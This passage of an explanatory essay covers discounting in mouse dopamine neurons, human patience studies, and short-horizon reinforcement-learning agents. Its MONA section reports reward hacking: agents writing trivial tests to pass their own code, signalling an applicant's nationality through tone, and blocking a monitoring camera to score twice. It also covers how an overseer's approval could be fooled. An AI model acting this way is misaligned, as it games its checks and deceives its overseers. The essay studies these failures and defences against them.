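A second experiment used a virtual corridor that moved past the mouse at a fixed speed, with water at the end after 7.35 seconds. The estimated value of the situation should rise as the water gets closer. Suppose it grows by 25% every second. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.8 multiplies the next estimate by 0.8, which cancels the growth, so there is no error. At 0.9, the discounted next estimate is 12.5% higher than the current one, and at 0.7 it is 12.5% lower. These errors grow along with the estimate, so neurons with discount factors above 0.8 should fire more and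 more as the water approaches, and those below 0.8 less and less.

Masset and colleagues saw both patterns. Of 90 neurons from 13 mice, 53 fired more as the water approached and 32 fired less. The discount factors that best explained these responses averaged 0.42 per second, a horizon of about 1.2 seconds. The team recorded 43 of the neurons in both experiments, and the neurons' discount factors in one experiment had a correlation of 0.45 with those in the other. This suggests that the discount factor is at least partly a fixed property of each cell.

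### What can a brain do with many discount factors?

With a single discount factor, a brain can't tell a small reward soon from a large reward later, because both can have the same discounted value. Two discount factors are enough to distinguish them. Suppose one reward is due, and a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 per second encodes its value as 7.29 while a neuron with a factor of 0.5 encodes it as 1.25. The ratio of these values is 5.83, which is $(0.9/0.5)^3$, so the reward is three seconds away. Dividing 7.29 by $0.9^3$ then gives the reward's full size, 10.

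Masset and colleagues used a more general version of this calculation to recover the delays fairly accurately from the neurons' firing. They also simulated agents that learned values in a 15-step maze and passed them to a separate network that produced the answer for a task. Agents with several discount factors could report a reward's value under hyperbolic discounting, but agents with only one could not do so reliably. In these simulations, gamma shaped what the agent learned, but the agent could weight the future differently when it used what it had learned.

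That freedom is limited in a real brain, because undoing a discount also magnifies noise. At a discount factor of 0.77 per second, a reward one minute away is discounted to about a seven-millionth of its full value. Neurons don't fire precisely enough for another part of the brain to recover the full value from such a small signal.

Having many discount factors may also explain why people and animals discount hyperbolically although single neurons don't. In the odor experiment, exponential curves fit the neurons better than hyperbolic ones. An earlier study had concluded the opposite, but Masset and colleagues think it overestimated the response at zero delay by using surprise rewards, which make these neurons fire strongly. If neurons discount at different exponential rates, their average falls quickly at first, then more slowly as only the patient neurons still contribute. When the decay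 rates $\lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the average is exactly hyperbolic:

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\, e^{-\lambda/k}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

Averaging gives distant rewards far more weight, but still too little to explain why people plan vacations. With $k = 0.58$ per second, which corresponds to the average neuron, a reward a month away keeps less than a millionth of its value.

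### From seconds to months

If the vacation planner's brain discounted everything at 0.56 per second, the weight on her first day at the beach would start with more than 650,000 zeros after the decimal point, yet she still books the trip. The mouse data can't show, however, that people plan without using a discount factor.

The longest wait in either experiment was under ten seconds. The imaginary neuron in the table, with its one-hour horizon, responds almost equally to all four odors, and so would a neuron with a one-year horizon. The experiments can therefore measure steep discounting accurately but can't distinguish one long horizon from another. They also don't show that the discount factors stay the same when an animal faces longer waits. The correlation between the two experiments is only weak evidence for that, since the waits were similar in both. And these were mice waiting for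 water, so a human brain could be quite different.

A farsighted brain might also need only short horizons. If Byrnes's learning rule works on successive thoughts, gamma applies only once when the planner's mind jumps from her passport to the beach. With a gamma of 0.56 per second, a jump that takes 0.3 seconds reduces the value by only 16%. A signal that reaches one or two seconds ahead could therefore attach value to something she won't enjoy for a month.

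If human dopamine neurons resemble those of mice, the findings count against one simple explanation of human patience, which is that people learn to plan a vacation a month ahead by passing value back through every moment in between. Some other process would have to make such planning possible, but recordings of dopamine neurons in thirsty mice don't show what it is.

Masset and colleagues also estimated each mouse's discounting from how much it licked before the water came, and found no correlation with the discount factors of its neurons. Licking is a crude measure of discounting, because a mouse that licks early isn't choosing between a sooner and a later reward, but this was the only test of whether a neuron's discount factor predicts behavior.

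### How do psychologists measure patience?

The standard test in people is the *delay-discounting task*, a series of choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A participant might choose between 20 euros now and 40 euros in a month. If she waits for the 40, the researchers next offer her 30 euros now. If she takes the 30, they offer 25, and so on in ever smaller steps. After a few choices they know roughly what amount now is worth the same to her as 40 euros in a month. They then repeat this for other delays.

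Researchers summarize the answers with one of two numbers. The first is $k$, which they get by fitting the hyperbolic formula and which is higher for less patient people. The second is the *area under the curve* when remaining value is plotted against delay, which is roughly the average share of its value that a reward keeps over the delays tested. The area is 1 for someone who doesn't discount at all and 0 for someone who cares only about now.

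*Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) reports an average log $k$ of −3.98 for its adolescent participants, with delays in days. If this is a natural logarithm, $k$ is about 0.019, so a reward loses half its value after about 53 days. For the average mouse neuron, the same loss took 1.2 seconds, roughly one four-millionth of the time.

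An extended concept, such as "I'm getting lunch", doesn't close this gap either. By the earlier formula, a value that rests on one unchanging concept falls hyperbolically, with $k = 1-\gamma$ for each step spent thinking about it. With the mouse neurons' gamma of 0.84 per step, the value would fall faster than it actually does if an adolescent thought about the money for more than one 0.3-second step every eight or nine days.

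### Does imagining the future make people more patient?

*Episodic future thinking* means vividly imagining a personal event in the future, such as a birthday dinner with its guests and food. On Byrnes's account, it could affect how people value later rewards, because a thought that contains a good outcome should get a higher valence than a thought of only a date and an amount.

Bromberg and colleagues asked 13- to 16-year-olds about events they expected in the coming months. On another day, the adolescents made 112 choices between 10 euros now and a larger sum later. In half of the choices, the screen also showed a short label, such as "Visit_Uncle", for an event due at the same time as the larger sum. In the other half, it showed a row of number signs. The researchers drew one choice at random and paid it out as a gift card, on the later date if the adolescent had chosen to wait.

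Among the 44 adolescents in the final analysis, $k$ was about 17% lower with the labels. The effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was 0.44. If the changes follow a bell curve, about two in three adolescents became more patient. At the average rates, 25 euros in 42 days was worth 14.00 euros now without a label and 15.20 with one. The area under the discounting curve rose from 0.44 to 0.50. The shift is real but small, and comparing the labels with a row of number signs is a weak test, because a personal event is more interesting whatever its date.

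In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) used a better comparison in an online study of 160 American adults. Half of them wrote about good events they expected over the next two years, and the other half wrote about good events from the past 60 hours. They then read their descriptions aloud while choosing between an amount now and a hypothetical 100 dollars later. The area under the curve was 0.65 for people who imagined the future and 0.53 for those who recalled recent events, so averaged over the two years, the later 100 dollars was worth about 65 dollars to the first group and 53 to the second. The groups differed by a little under half a standard deviation.

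Brown and Stein (2022), in *Putting prospection into practice*, report that a meta-analysis by Rösch and colleagues of 174 effects from 48 articles also found that episodic future thinking has a medium-sized effect on delay discounting. In the most recent review, *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, Chen, Wang and Fan (2026) conclude that it reduces discounting in people with substance use disorders too, though they want future studies to pay attention to sample size.

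The results are mixed. Brown and Stein list two experiments with cigarette smokers in which imagining the future didn't significantly reduce discounting by itself, and another study in which a week of daily practice made no difference. The comparison groups may explain part of the inconsistency. *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology* (Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2019) notes that "recent" events in control groups have ranged from one to 12 days old, and that thinking about the past can lead people to think about the future.

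Participants may also guess what the researchers want. Someone who reads aloud about a family reunion in two years and then chooses between money now and money in two years could easily work out which choice would please the experimenter. Brown and Stein say online studies make this an unlikely explanation for the effect, but nobody knows whether the same is true in laboratories and clinics, where a researcher may be in the room. The adolescents had fewer clues, since Bromberg and colleagues told them the labels were there to help them tell the delays apart.

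Imagining the future probably makes people choose more patiently for a short time. This effect is hard to dismiss, given the 48 articles and the fairly similar results in teenagers and adults. The evidence that it happens because people judge a plan by its outcome is much weaker.

### Does the imagined outcome do the work?

In most of these experiments, the imagined event doesn't depend on the choice. The adolescent will visit his uncle whether he takes 10 euros today or 25 later. By contrast, the vacation planner will get to the beach only if she books the trip. An agent that scored each option by its consequences would have no reason to count the visit in favor of waiting.

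O'Donnell and colleagues also found that the events people read about didn't have to take place when the money would arrive. Shuffling the events, so that a person might think about next week while choosing about money due next year, worked just as well as matching them. Perhaps imagining several future events puts people in a generally more forward-looking frame of mind.

Emotion is another possible explanation. In three experiments described in *The Value of Emotion*, participants chose later rewards more often after imagining pleasant future events and less often after imagining unpleasant ones, while neutral events made no difference. This fits Byrnes's idea that the valence of a thought depends on everything in it. A happy thought about the uncle could raise the valence of "25 euros in 42 days" because both are in mind together, much as the flu felt like true love in Barrett's story.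 The later reward's added appeal would then have little to do with its own consequences.

In *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues (2019) report that other researchers have found that imagining neutral or even unpleasant future events also increases patience. Ciaramelli's team suspected that people become more patient when they think about something other than their present situation. They split 250 people into four groups, and had each group either imagine the future, remember the past, imagine a different present or describe their actual surroundings. Afterwards the groups were equally patient.

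The researchers found a difference only among the 88 people who gave the highest rating for vividness (or for attention, in the group that described its surroundings). Among them, people who did any of the three kinds of imagining were more patient than people who described their surroundings. Earlier work had given the team a reason to expect this, but the result is weak evidence because the subgroups had only 16 to 25 people each and the main comparison had found no difference.

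Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, ran three experiments on memory and got different results. In the first, recalling happy memories made 58 students more patient when patience was measured by the area under the curve, but not when it was measured by $k$. The second found no reliable benefit. In the third, imagining future events increased patience, but recalling past ones didn't. For the first experiment, the team also reports no significant effect on the logarithm of $k$ but a borderline one on its natural logarithm. Those two tests should have given the same result, because changing the base of a logarithm only multiplies every value by a constant.

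The best evidence that content matters comes from thoughts about the reward itself. According to Brown and Stein, the meta-analysis found larger effects when the imagined events were vivid, pleasant and related to the person's goals or to the reward on offer. Duff and colleagues cite a study in which asking people what they could buy for 42 dollars in four months was enough to produce the effect. Describing one's ideal future self had no such effect. If people were only becoming more forward-looking in general, describing an ideal self should have worked too.

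Brain scans are consistent with this picture but don't settle it. In *A Reduction in Delay Discounting by Using Episodic Future Imagination*, Hu, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2017) scanned 22 people who had eight seconds to imagine an event in detail while considering a choice. Those whose patience increased most also showed stronger coupling between the hippocampus, which supports memory for personal events, and a region involved in valuation. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* describes a study by Mitchell and colleagues in which another valuation region was less active when people imagined enjoying something in the future than when they imagined enjoying it now. People whose activity in that region dropped less made more patient choices a week later. So the brain may value an imagined pleasure less the further off it is, and a penalty like that would stop an agent from fully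 escaping discounting.

### People who can't picture a beach

Damage to the hippocampus can cause severe amnesia and often affects imagination too. *From memory to prospection* describes an experiment in which patients with this damage tried to imagine lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Healthy people came up with detailed scenes, but some patients could imagine only the sky.

People with hippocampal amnesia who can't imagine detailed future events apparently don't discount very steeply, which suggests that ordinary patience doesn't depend on picturing the outcome. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* reports that Kwan and colleagues found such patients' future-oriented decisions relatively intact. In a later study, amnesic patients again discounted about as much as healthy people. When the researchers prompted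 everyone to imagine spending the later reward, only the healthy participants became more patient.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that vivid imagination is the source of human farsightedness. It suggests that imagination can add to patience, but that people have a good deal of patience without it. The second claim is more secure than the first, because studies disagree about whether prompts help amnesic patients. According to Ciaramelli and colleagues, Palombo and colleagues found that prompts don't help, while Kwan and colleagues found that they do. Patients with this kind of damage are also rare, so studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a real difference between patients and controls.

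*A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* cites several studies in which hippocampal damage made rats discount more steeply. One possible reason rats differ from people here is that a person reads the amount and the delay on a screen, while a rat has to learn them by experience. People with hippocampal damage also do badly when they have to learn what their options are worth. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that they never developed the normal preference for the better decks in a gambling game with four decks of cards.

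Amnesic patients may rely on general knowledge. Psychologists distinguish imagining a future event from *semantic future thinking*, which is knowing facts about the future. In Brown and Stein's example, a fan could imagine traveling to France for the 2023 Rugby World Cup, or could just know that France would host it. *Attention and working memory* notes that general knowledge of a situation can be enough to work out how it will develop. An amnesic patient can know that she will need groceries next month and that 100 dollars buys more than 50, without picturing the store.

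Byrnes's account can accommodate this because a thought in his model can be a concept without a picture, such as "I'm getting lunch" or "I'll have more money in March". The amnesia studies therefore count against vivid imagery as a requirement, but they neither contradict nor confirm the idea that people judge a plan by its content. A patient could follow a rule of thumb she learned before her injury, such as that doubling your money is worth a month's wait, without considering what the money is for.

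### A discount rate is not a gamma

The $k$ that researchers fit to someone's choices describes those choices, and we can't infer from it whether a circuit in her brain multiplies anything by gamma.

Suppose a person treats 25 euros in 42 days as worth 14 euros now. She might multiply its value by 0.986 for each day of delay. Or she might not discount at all, but think there is a 1.4% chance each day that the payment will fall through. These two explanations predict the same choices for every amount and delay, so choices between dated sums can't separate them. She might instead subtract a flat 11 euros for the nuisance of waiting six weeks. Researchers could detect this by doubling the later reward to 50 euros, which would then be worth 39 euros to her now, instead of the 28 expected under the first two explanations.

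Fitted rates also change too easily to reflect one fixed number. In the study by Ciaramelli and colleagues, the same people discounted food more steeply than money, and the adolescents became more patient whenever a label appeared on the screen. A brain with many discount factors could produce such changes by relying on different neurons at different times, but Masset and colleagues say it is an open question how the brain would select those neurons.

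Changing a person's fitted discount rate doesn't necessarily change how she lives, either. Brown and Stein describe a 24-week trial in which overweight adults with prediabetes regularly practiced imagining the future alongside a weight-loss program. By the end, these adults discounted less than the control group, but they lost no more weight and their blood sugar was no better.

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2021) offers a way to think about such failures in *When will's wont wants wanting*. He approaches conflicts between short-term temptations and long-term goals through several distinctions from reinforcement learning. One is between *Pavlovian* responses, which a cue triggers automatically, and *instrumental* actions, which an animal learns because of their results. Another is between model-based planning and *model-free* control, which relies on stored values. He also distinguishes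 wanting something from liking it, and external actions from internal ones, such as deciding what to think about.

These distinctions show how someone can act impatiently without discounting the future steeply. Suppose the vacation planner is saving for her trip and passes a bakery. The smell draws her in automatically, and her habit of buying a pastry there relies on a stored value that her brain never compared with the price of a flight. If she stops to think about the beach, she may walk on. A psychologist who fitted a discount rate to her choices would find her much less patient at the bakery than at her desk, even if every discount factor in her brain stayed the same.

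## Can an artificial agent trained with a short horizon pursue distant outcomes?

Engineers can lower an artificial agent's discount factor and watch what happens, which nobody can do with a person. Lowering gamma made some of the planners described earlier guess before they had enough evidence. Other researchers have trained agents with a low gamma, or with no regard for later rewards, and still got behavior that benefits them later by changing the reward. If the immediate reward already includes an estimate of what will follow, an agent can ignore later rewards and still choose actions that lead to good long-term results.

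### Putting a forecast into the reward

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take a task with discount factor $\gamma$ and train the agent with a smaller one, $\gamma'$. To make up for the cut, they supply a *heuristic* $h$, which guesses how much reward will follow from each situation. The agent's reward becomes

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + (\gamma - \gamma') \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s')$$

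The agent's modified reward is its usual reward plus a share of the guessed value of the situation it reaches next. The bigger the cut from $\gamma$ to $\gamma'$, the bigger this share. At $\gamma' = 0$, the agent just takes the action with the highest modified reward.

A perfect guess would be $V^*$, the solution to the Bellman equation for the original task. If we use $V^*$ both as the guess and as the agent's own values, the Bellman equation for the modified task becomes

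$$\max_a \Big[\, r + (\gamma - \gamma') \sum_{s'} P\, V^* + \gamma' \sum_{s'} P\, V^* \Big] = \max_a \Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P\, V^* \Big] = V^*(s)$$

So $V^*$ also solves the modified task, and $\gamma'$ cancels. Each action has the same value as in the original task, so the best behavior is the same, even at $\gamma' = 0$.

*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) gives an example of an agent at a fork with two steps remaining. Going left brings a reward of 0.5 on each step, while going right brings nothing on the first step and 2 on the second. Right is worth more without discounting, 2 compared with 1. With discounting, left is worth $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$ and right is worth $2\gamma$, so the agent goes left whenever $\gamma$ is below 1/3.

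We can apply Cheng and colleagues' formula to this fork, with $\gamma = 1$ in the original task and $\gamma' = 0.2$ in training. After the first step, the remaining reward is 0.5 on the left and 2 on the right, so those are the perfect guesses. Left is then worth $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and right is worth $0 + 0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 2 = 2$. These values equal the undiscounted totals, and the agent goes right.

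The last column of the table gives the lowest guess for the right branch that still makes the agent choose that branch, if the guess for the left branch is correct.

| $\gamma'$ | Left and right with no guess | Left and right with perfect guesses | Guess for the right branch must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 1 and 2 | 0.33 |
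| 0.6 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 |

An agent with a shorter horizon needs a more accurate heuristic, and a partly correct one can be worse than none. At $\gamma' = 0.4$ the agent goes right without any help. But if the heuristic correctly assigns 0.5 to the left and wrongly assigns nothing to the right, the agent values left at 1 and right at only 0.8, so it goes left.

Adding the same amount to every guess does no harm, because only the differences between situations affect the choice. Suppose that, apart from such a shift, every guess is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Cheng and colleagues prove that an agent that solves the modified task perfectly then loses at most

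$$\frac{(1-\gamma')^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \varepsilon$$

in the original one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $4\varepsilon$ if $\gamma' = 0.98$, $100\varepsilon$ if $\gamma' = 0.9$ and $10{,}000\varepsilon$ if $\gamma' = 0$.

The last figure is much too pessimistic. An agent with $\gamma' = 0$ loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ per choice, when its guess is $\varepsilon$ too high for a bad option and $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one. Summed over all future choices with the original discount, the loss is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $198\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no situation is worth more than 100, so an agent with errors of just 0.1 could still lose about a fifth of the maximum.

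### Where does a good guess come from?

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of ten positions. Going right brings a penalty at first and a larger reward later, while a small reward lies close by on the left. With the original gamma of 0.9, the best policy is always to go right. With gamma cut to 0.45 and no guess, the agent behaves shortsightedly.

They then kept the reduced gamma and tried two guesses of long-run value. The long-run value of wandering at random restored the best behavior, but the long-run value of behaving like the shortsighted agent did not. Wandering at random earns less from the starting position than acting shortsightedly does, but it sometimes reaches the better region on the right, so its values rise in that direction.

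This matters for an agent that has to supply its own guesses, because if it learns them from its own shortsighted behavior, it may never discover the distant outcomes it is missing.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs for each. In one, an arm must reach a target and gets a reward of −1 until it does. The engineers' guess was based mainly on the distance to the target. The standard algorithm struggled, but with the guess it soon did as well as possible. For the other four, the team learned the guess from recordings of partly trained agents. These robots generally learned faster, although the gain was small for one, and another may have settled on a worse way of moving. Shortening the horizon without a useful guess brought no further improvement.

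These experiments are stronger evidence that the method speeds up learning than that an agent can stay farsighted with a low $\gamma$. The method normally raises $\gamma'$ back towards $\gamma$ during training, so the agent ends up solving the original task. But for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule kept $\gamma'$ at about 95% of $\gamma$ throughout. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, this would shorten the discount horizon from 100 steps to 17.

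### Why credit for progress isn't enough

An older method, *potential-based reward shaping*, also rewards an agent for reaching promising situations. It leaves gamma unchanged and adds $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to each reward, so the agent gains when it moves somewhere better and loses when it moves somewhere worse.

Over a whole plan, these additions cancel, because the agent gains $h$ when it arrives in a situation and loses it when it leaves. If nothing follows the end of the task, only $-h$ of the starting situation remains, which is the same for every plan. At the fork with $\gamma = 0.2$, left is worth $0.6 - h$ and right is worth $0.4 - h$, where $h$ is the starting situation's value, so the agent still goes left. This kind of shaping can help an agent learn, but it can't make the agent give more weight to distant rewards.

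The result changes if the designer computes the shaping with a higher gamma than the agent uses. With $\gamma = 1$ for the shaping and 0.2 for the agent, left is worth 1 and right 2, again minus a constant, so the agent goes right. Cheng and colleagues' method is equivalent to this mismatched version, apart from a change that doesn't affect the choice. It works because somebody has valued the future at a higher gamma than the agent's.

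### Learning a substitute reward

Tessler and Mannor wanted to maximize the undiscounted total of rewards in tasks of fixed length, using algorithms that become unstable when gamma is close to 1. They therefore trained the agent on a substitute reward. In principle, a simple one works for any gamma above zero. If the designer divides the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, the discount cancels and the agent maximizes the original total.

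The required rewards soon become enormous, however. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward at step 1,000 has to be about $6 \times 10^{45}$ times its normal size. The reward also has to depend on the time step. Rescaling fails at $\gamma = 0$, since the agent counts only the first reward. No substitute reward can then rank every pair of plans correctly, although one can still make the best action score highest.

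Tessler and Mannor train a second network to produce the substitute reward. It learns from recorded stretches of behavior to assign rewards so that the stretch with the larger true total also has the larger discounted total of substitute rewards. The agent never receives the true reward. They compared this method with standard training on Hopper, over 1,000 steps and with five runs at each gamma. The table gives the average undiscounted scores.

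| Gamma | Discount horizon in steps | Standard reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | no limit | 1,474 | 1,331 |

With the substitute reward, an agent with a 50-step horizon does nearly as well as a standard agent with a 100-step horizon. At the shortest horizons, scores improve by a large proportion but remain poor. The substitute reward stops helping when gamma is above 0.99. The gain at 0.995 is much smaller than the differences between runs, and at 1 the average score is lower than with the standard reward. The problem at these values is noise in learning rather than shortsightedness. That noise grows as gamma approaches 1, and the substitute reward doesn't reduce it.

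A good score on Hopper also doesn't require the agent to care much about step 1,000. A robot that hops well and stays upright for the next few seconds will probably do well over the whole run, much like the agents that collected items with a 16-step horizon. The second network trained on stretches of at most 100 steps, so it never directly compared outcomes further apart than that. The method's apparent foresight comes from training this network on runs whose results are already recorded.

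### Approval from an overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use similar mathematics to try to stop agents from finding long-run plans that people don't understand, whereas Cheng's team wanted agents to find good long-run plans sooner. Farquhar's team is worried about *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and especially about hacks that take several steps to set up.

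MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Future rewards don't appear at all, which is equivalent to $\gamma = 0$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best achievable value of what follows, the agent behaves optimally over the whole task. This is Cheng and colleagues' perfect guess with $\gamma' = 0$, and the MONA team calls the two methods formally similar.

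In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. An automatic rater scored the tests for correctness. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs easily passed. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA version had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, although both versions received the same ratings.

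In the second experiment, a language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to signal the nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and expressed more doubt about an English applicant with identical figures. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

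Neither experiment involves a distant outcome, since each has only two steps. In the loan task, the overseer's judgment may also have had little effect on the results. The team once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. They suspect the model already tended not to mention it.

The third experiment is a better test of foresight. An agent on a small grid with two boxes has to push one into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one of the boxes, it can push both in and collect the reward twice. The overseer's approval comes from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended.

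*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version, using the original team's released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. An agent that optimizes a single step can evidently finish a many-step task if it receives approval for the steps that help.

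This version of the agent is shortsighted even though its published training code sets gamma, the discount factor, to 1, which on its own would weight every later reward equally. The code cuts each episode into one-step pieces, so nothing beyond the cut affects the training target.

The quality of the approval matters, just as the quality of the guess did at the fork. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent itself needed a longer horizon to finish the task, and longer horizons made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, they could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. Heath replaced the exact approval with one learned from data. The best of these agents didn't hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about learned approval, because the agent trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with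 around a million in the original.

### Can approval bring the long-term planning back?

MONA keeps an agent's future rewards from influencing its training, but the overseer's forecasts can bring that influence back. In one version of the loan experiment, a summary's approval was based on the result when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Its horizon was still one step, but its reward now depended on what happened later. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the plan's actual outcome.

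Human judgment can also be fooled. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan raised an objection from researcher Richard Ngo with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a person approves its first paragraph because she imagines the finished book selling well. If she doesn't notice that the book will be propaganda, she rewards the first step of a long plan she would have rejected. The AI then learns to plan far ahead, even though each update is based on a single paragraph.

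Lindner argued earlier in the conversation that the first steps of a hack usually look strange to people, who would therefore tend to approve of them less than of an ordinary plan. This is plausible when the first step is blocking a camera, but less convincing when it is a skilled writer's opening paragraph.

Ngo's objection and the original experiments support the same conclusion: a one-step training target doesn't limit how distant the consequences that shape an agent's behavior can be. How far ahead the overseer looks sets that limit. Keeping the agent's behavior short-term would require restricting the overseer's forecasts as well as gamma.

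### World-model agents

An agent that learns inside its own world model is closer to Byrnes's proposal than the agents described so far, which get their foresight from outside. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying quadrotors, still treats the third version of Dreamer as representative of the approach.

A Dreamer agent learns a world model from recorded experience, imagines short sequences of events inside it, and uses them to train both its value function and its *policy*, the network that picks actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training target as

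$$V^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \big( (1-\lambda)\, V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\, V^\lambda_{t+1} \big)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is an imagined reward, $z_{t+1}$ is the next imagined situation, and $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on further imagined steps instead of the value estimate at the next one. When the imagined sequence ends, the value estimate for its last situation stands in for everything later.

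According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third version of Dreamer imagines 15 steps ahead for every task, with a discount horizon of 333 steps (a gamma of 0.997) and $\lambda = 0.95$. With this $\lambda$, about half the weight on value estimates falls on the one at the end of the 15 steps, and the rest on earlier ones.

None of this removes the discount. As with the discounted planner described earlier, looking further ahead makes no difference if the value estimates are correct, and neither does changing $\lambda$. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 5% of its value whether the agent imagines 15 steps or 500.

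In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) keep the gamma of 0.997 for Dreamer 4. In their main test, the agent has to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recordings of human players. It acts 20 times a second, so its discount horizon is about 17 seconds. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. At Dreamer 4's gamma, a reward that far away keeps about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ of its value.

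Dreamer 4 nevertheless found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games. The designers had divided the game into tasks, each with its own reward, and during the test the agent received prompts for these tasks in a fixed order. It had also learned to imitate people who knew what the early tasks were for. The agent never had to value a diamond 20 minutes in advance, because the designers and the human players already knew that getting diamonds requires tools and making tools requires wood.

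Like Byrnes's temporally extended concepts, such as "I'm getting lunch," a prompt stays active until the task is done, and the agent's value estimates depend on it. Dreamer 4 can take in only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it relies on the prompt to keep pursuing the task. Unlike a person deciding to get lunch, though, Dreamer 4 gets its goals from a list instead of choosing them itself.

### Do language-model agents discount?

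Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If an algorithm discounted by a factor of 0.99 per token, the first token of a 10,000-token answer would get about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ of the credit for a correct result. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to discount within an answer.

One common training method, group relative policy optimization, has no gamma to set in its usual version. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its R1 reasoning model in 2025. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. Every token in an answer then receives the same credit, based on how that answer's score compares with the others.

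Agents that work through many rounds of actions and results are harder to find out about. Developers could discount per round, which would be much milder. At 0.99 per round, the first of 100 rounds would still get 37% of the credit. Companies often don't publish such settings. Farquhar and colleagues describe their language-model experiments in detail but say they can't share some proprietary details of the training procedure. An undiscounted target is common when the model writes a single answer, but it is unclear whether the leading agents of 2025 and 2026 discount over longer tasks.

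Even an undiscounted target leaves out rewards from after the episode. Language models can also get long-range behavior from sources other than reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. The people who wrote the training text had planned ahead, and the model learned to continue as they would. A model can also learn a character in training and pursue goals that its rewards never directly encouraged.

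### How close is this to a brain-like AGI?

MONA's approval resembles the Approval Reward that Byrnes thinks keeps people working on long-term plans, since both reward a step now for what it is expected to lead to. But in MONA the judgment comes from an overseer rather than from the agent itself. The vacation planner stops booking as soon as she hears that the resort will close. A MONA agent's training would change only after its overseer had heard the news and withdrawn approval. After training, the agent could respond by itself only if it had learned to predict what the overseer would now think.

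The planner's long effective horizon is therefore her own, while the MONA agent's may come partly from someone else, as the robot arm's did when it used the engineers' guess.

Dreamer has a world model and a value function, as a brain-like AGI would. But it imagines events one step at a time, discounts at each step, and uses the results to train its policy in advance. It doesn't compare imagined outcomes when it acts. Byrnes's agent would judge a plan while thinking about it, and could imagine the passport office and then the beach without imagining the steps between.

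The experiments with substitute rewards and approval confirm one part of the case against gamma, that a low discount factor doesn't make behavior shortsighted if the reward already contains a good forecast. But they don't test whether an agent that learned its values at a low gamma could produce that forecast itself, as a brain-like AGI would have to do. In Cheng and colleagues' chain, a guess based on shortsighted behavior kept the agent shortsighted. A brain-like AGI might avoid this by scoring imagined outcomes without a penalty for delay, or through innate rewards for thoughts about the future, but none of the agents in these experiments has either feature.

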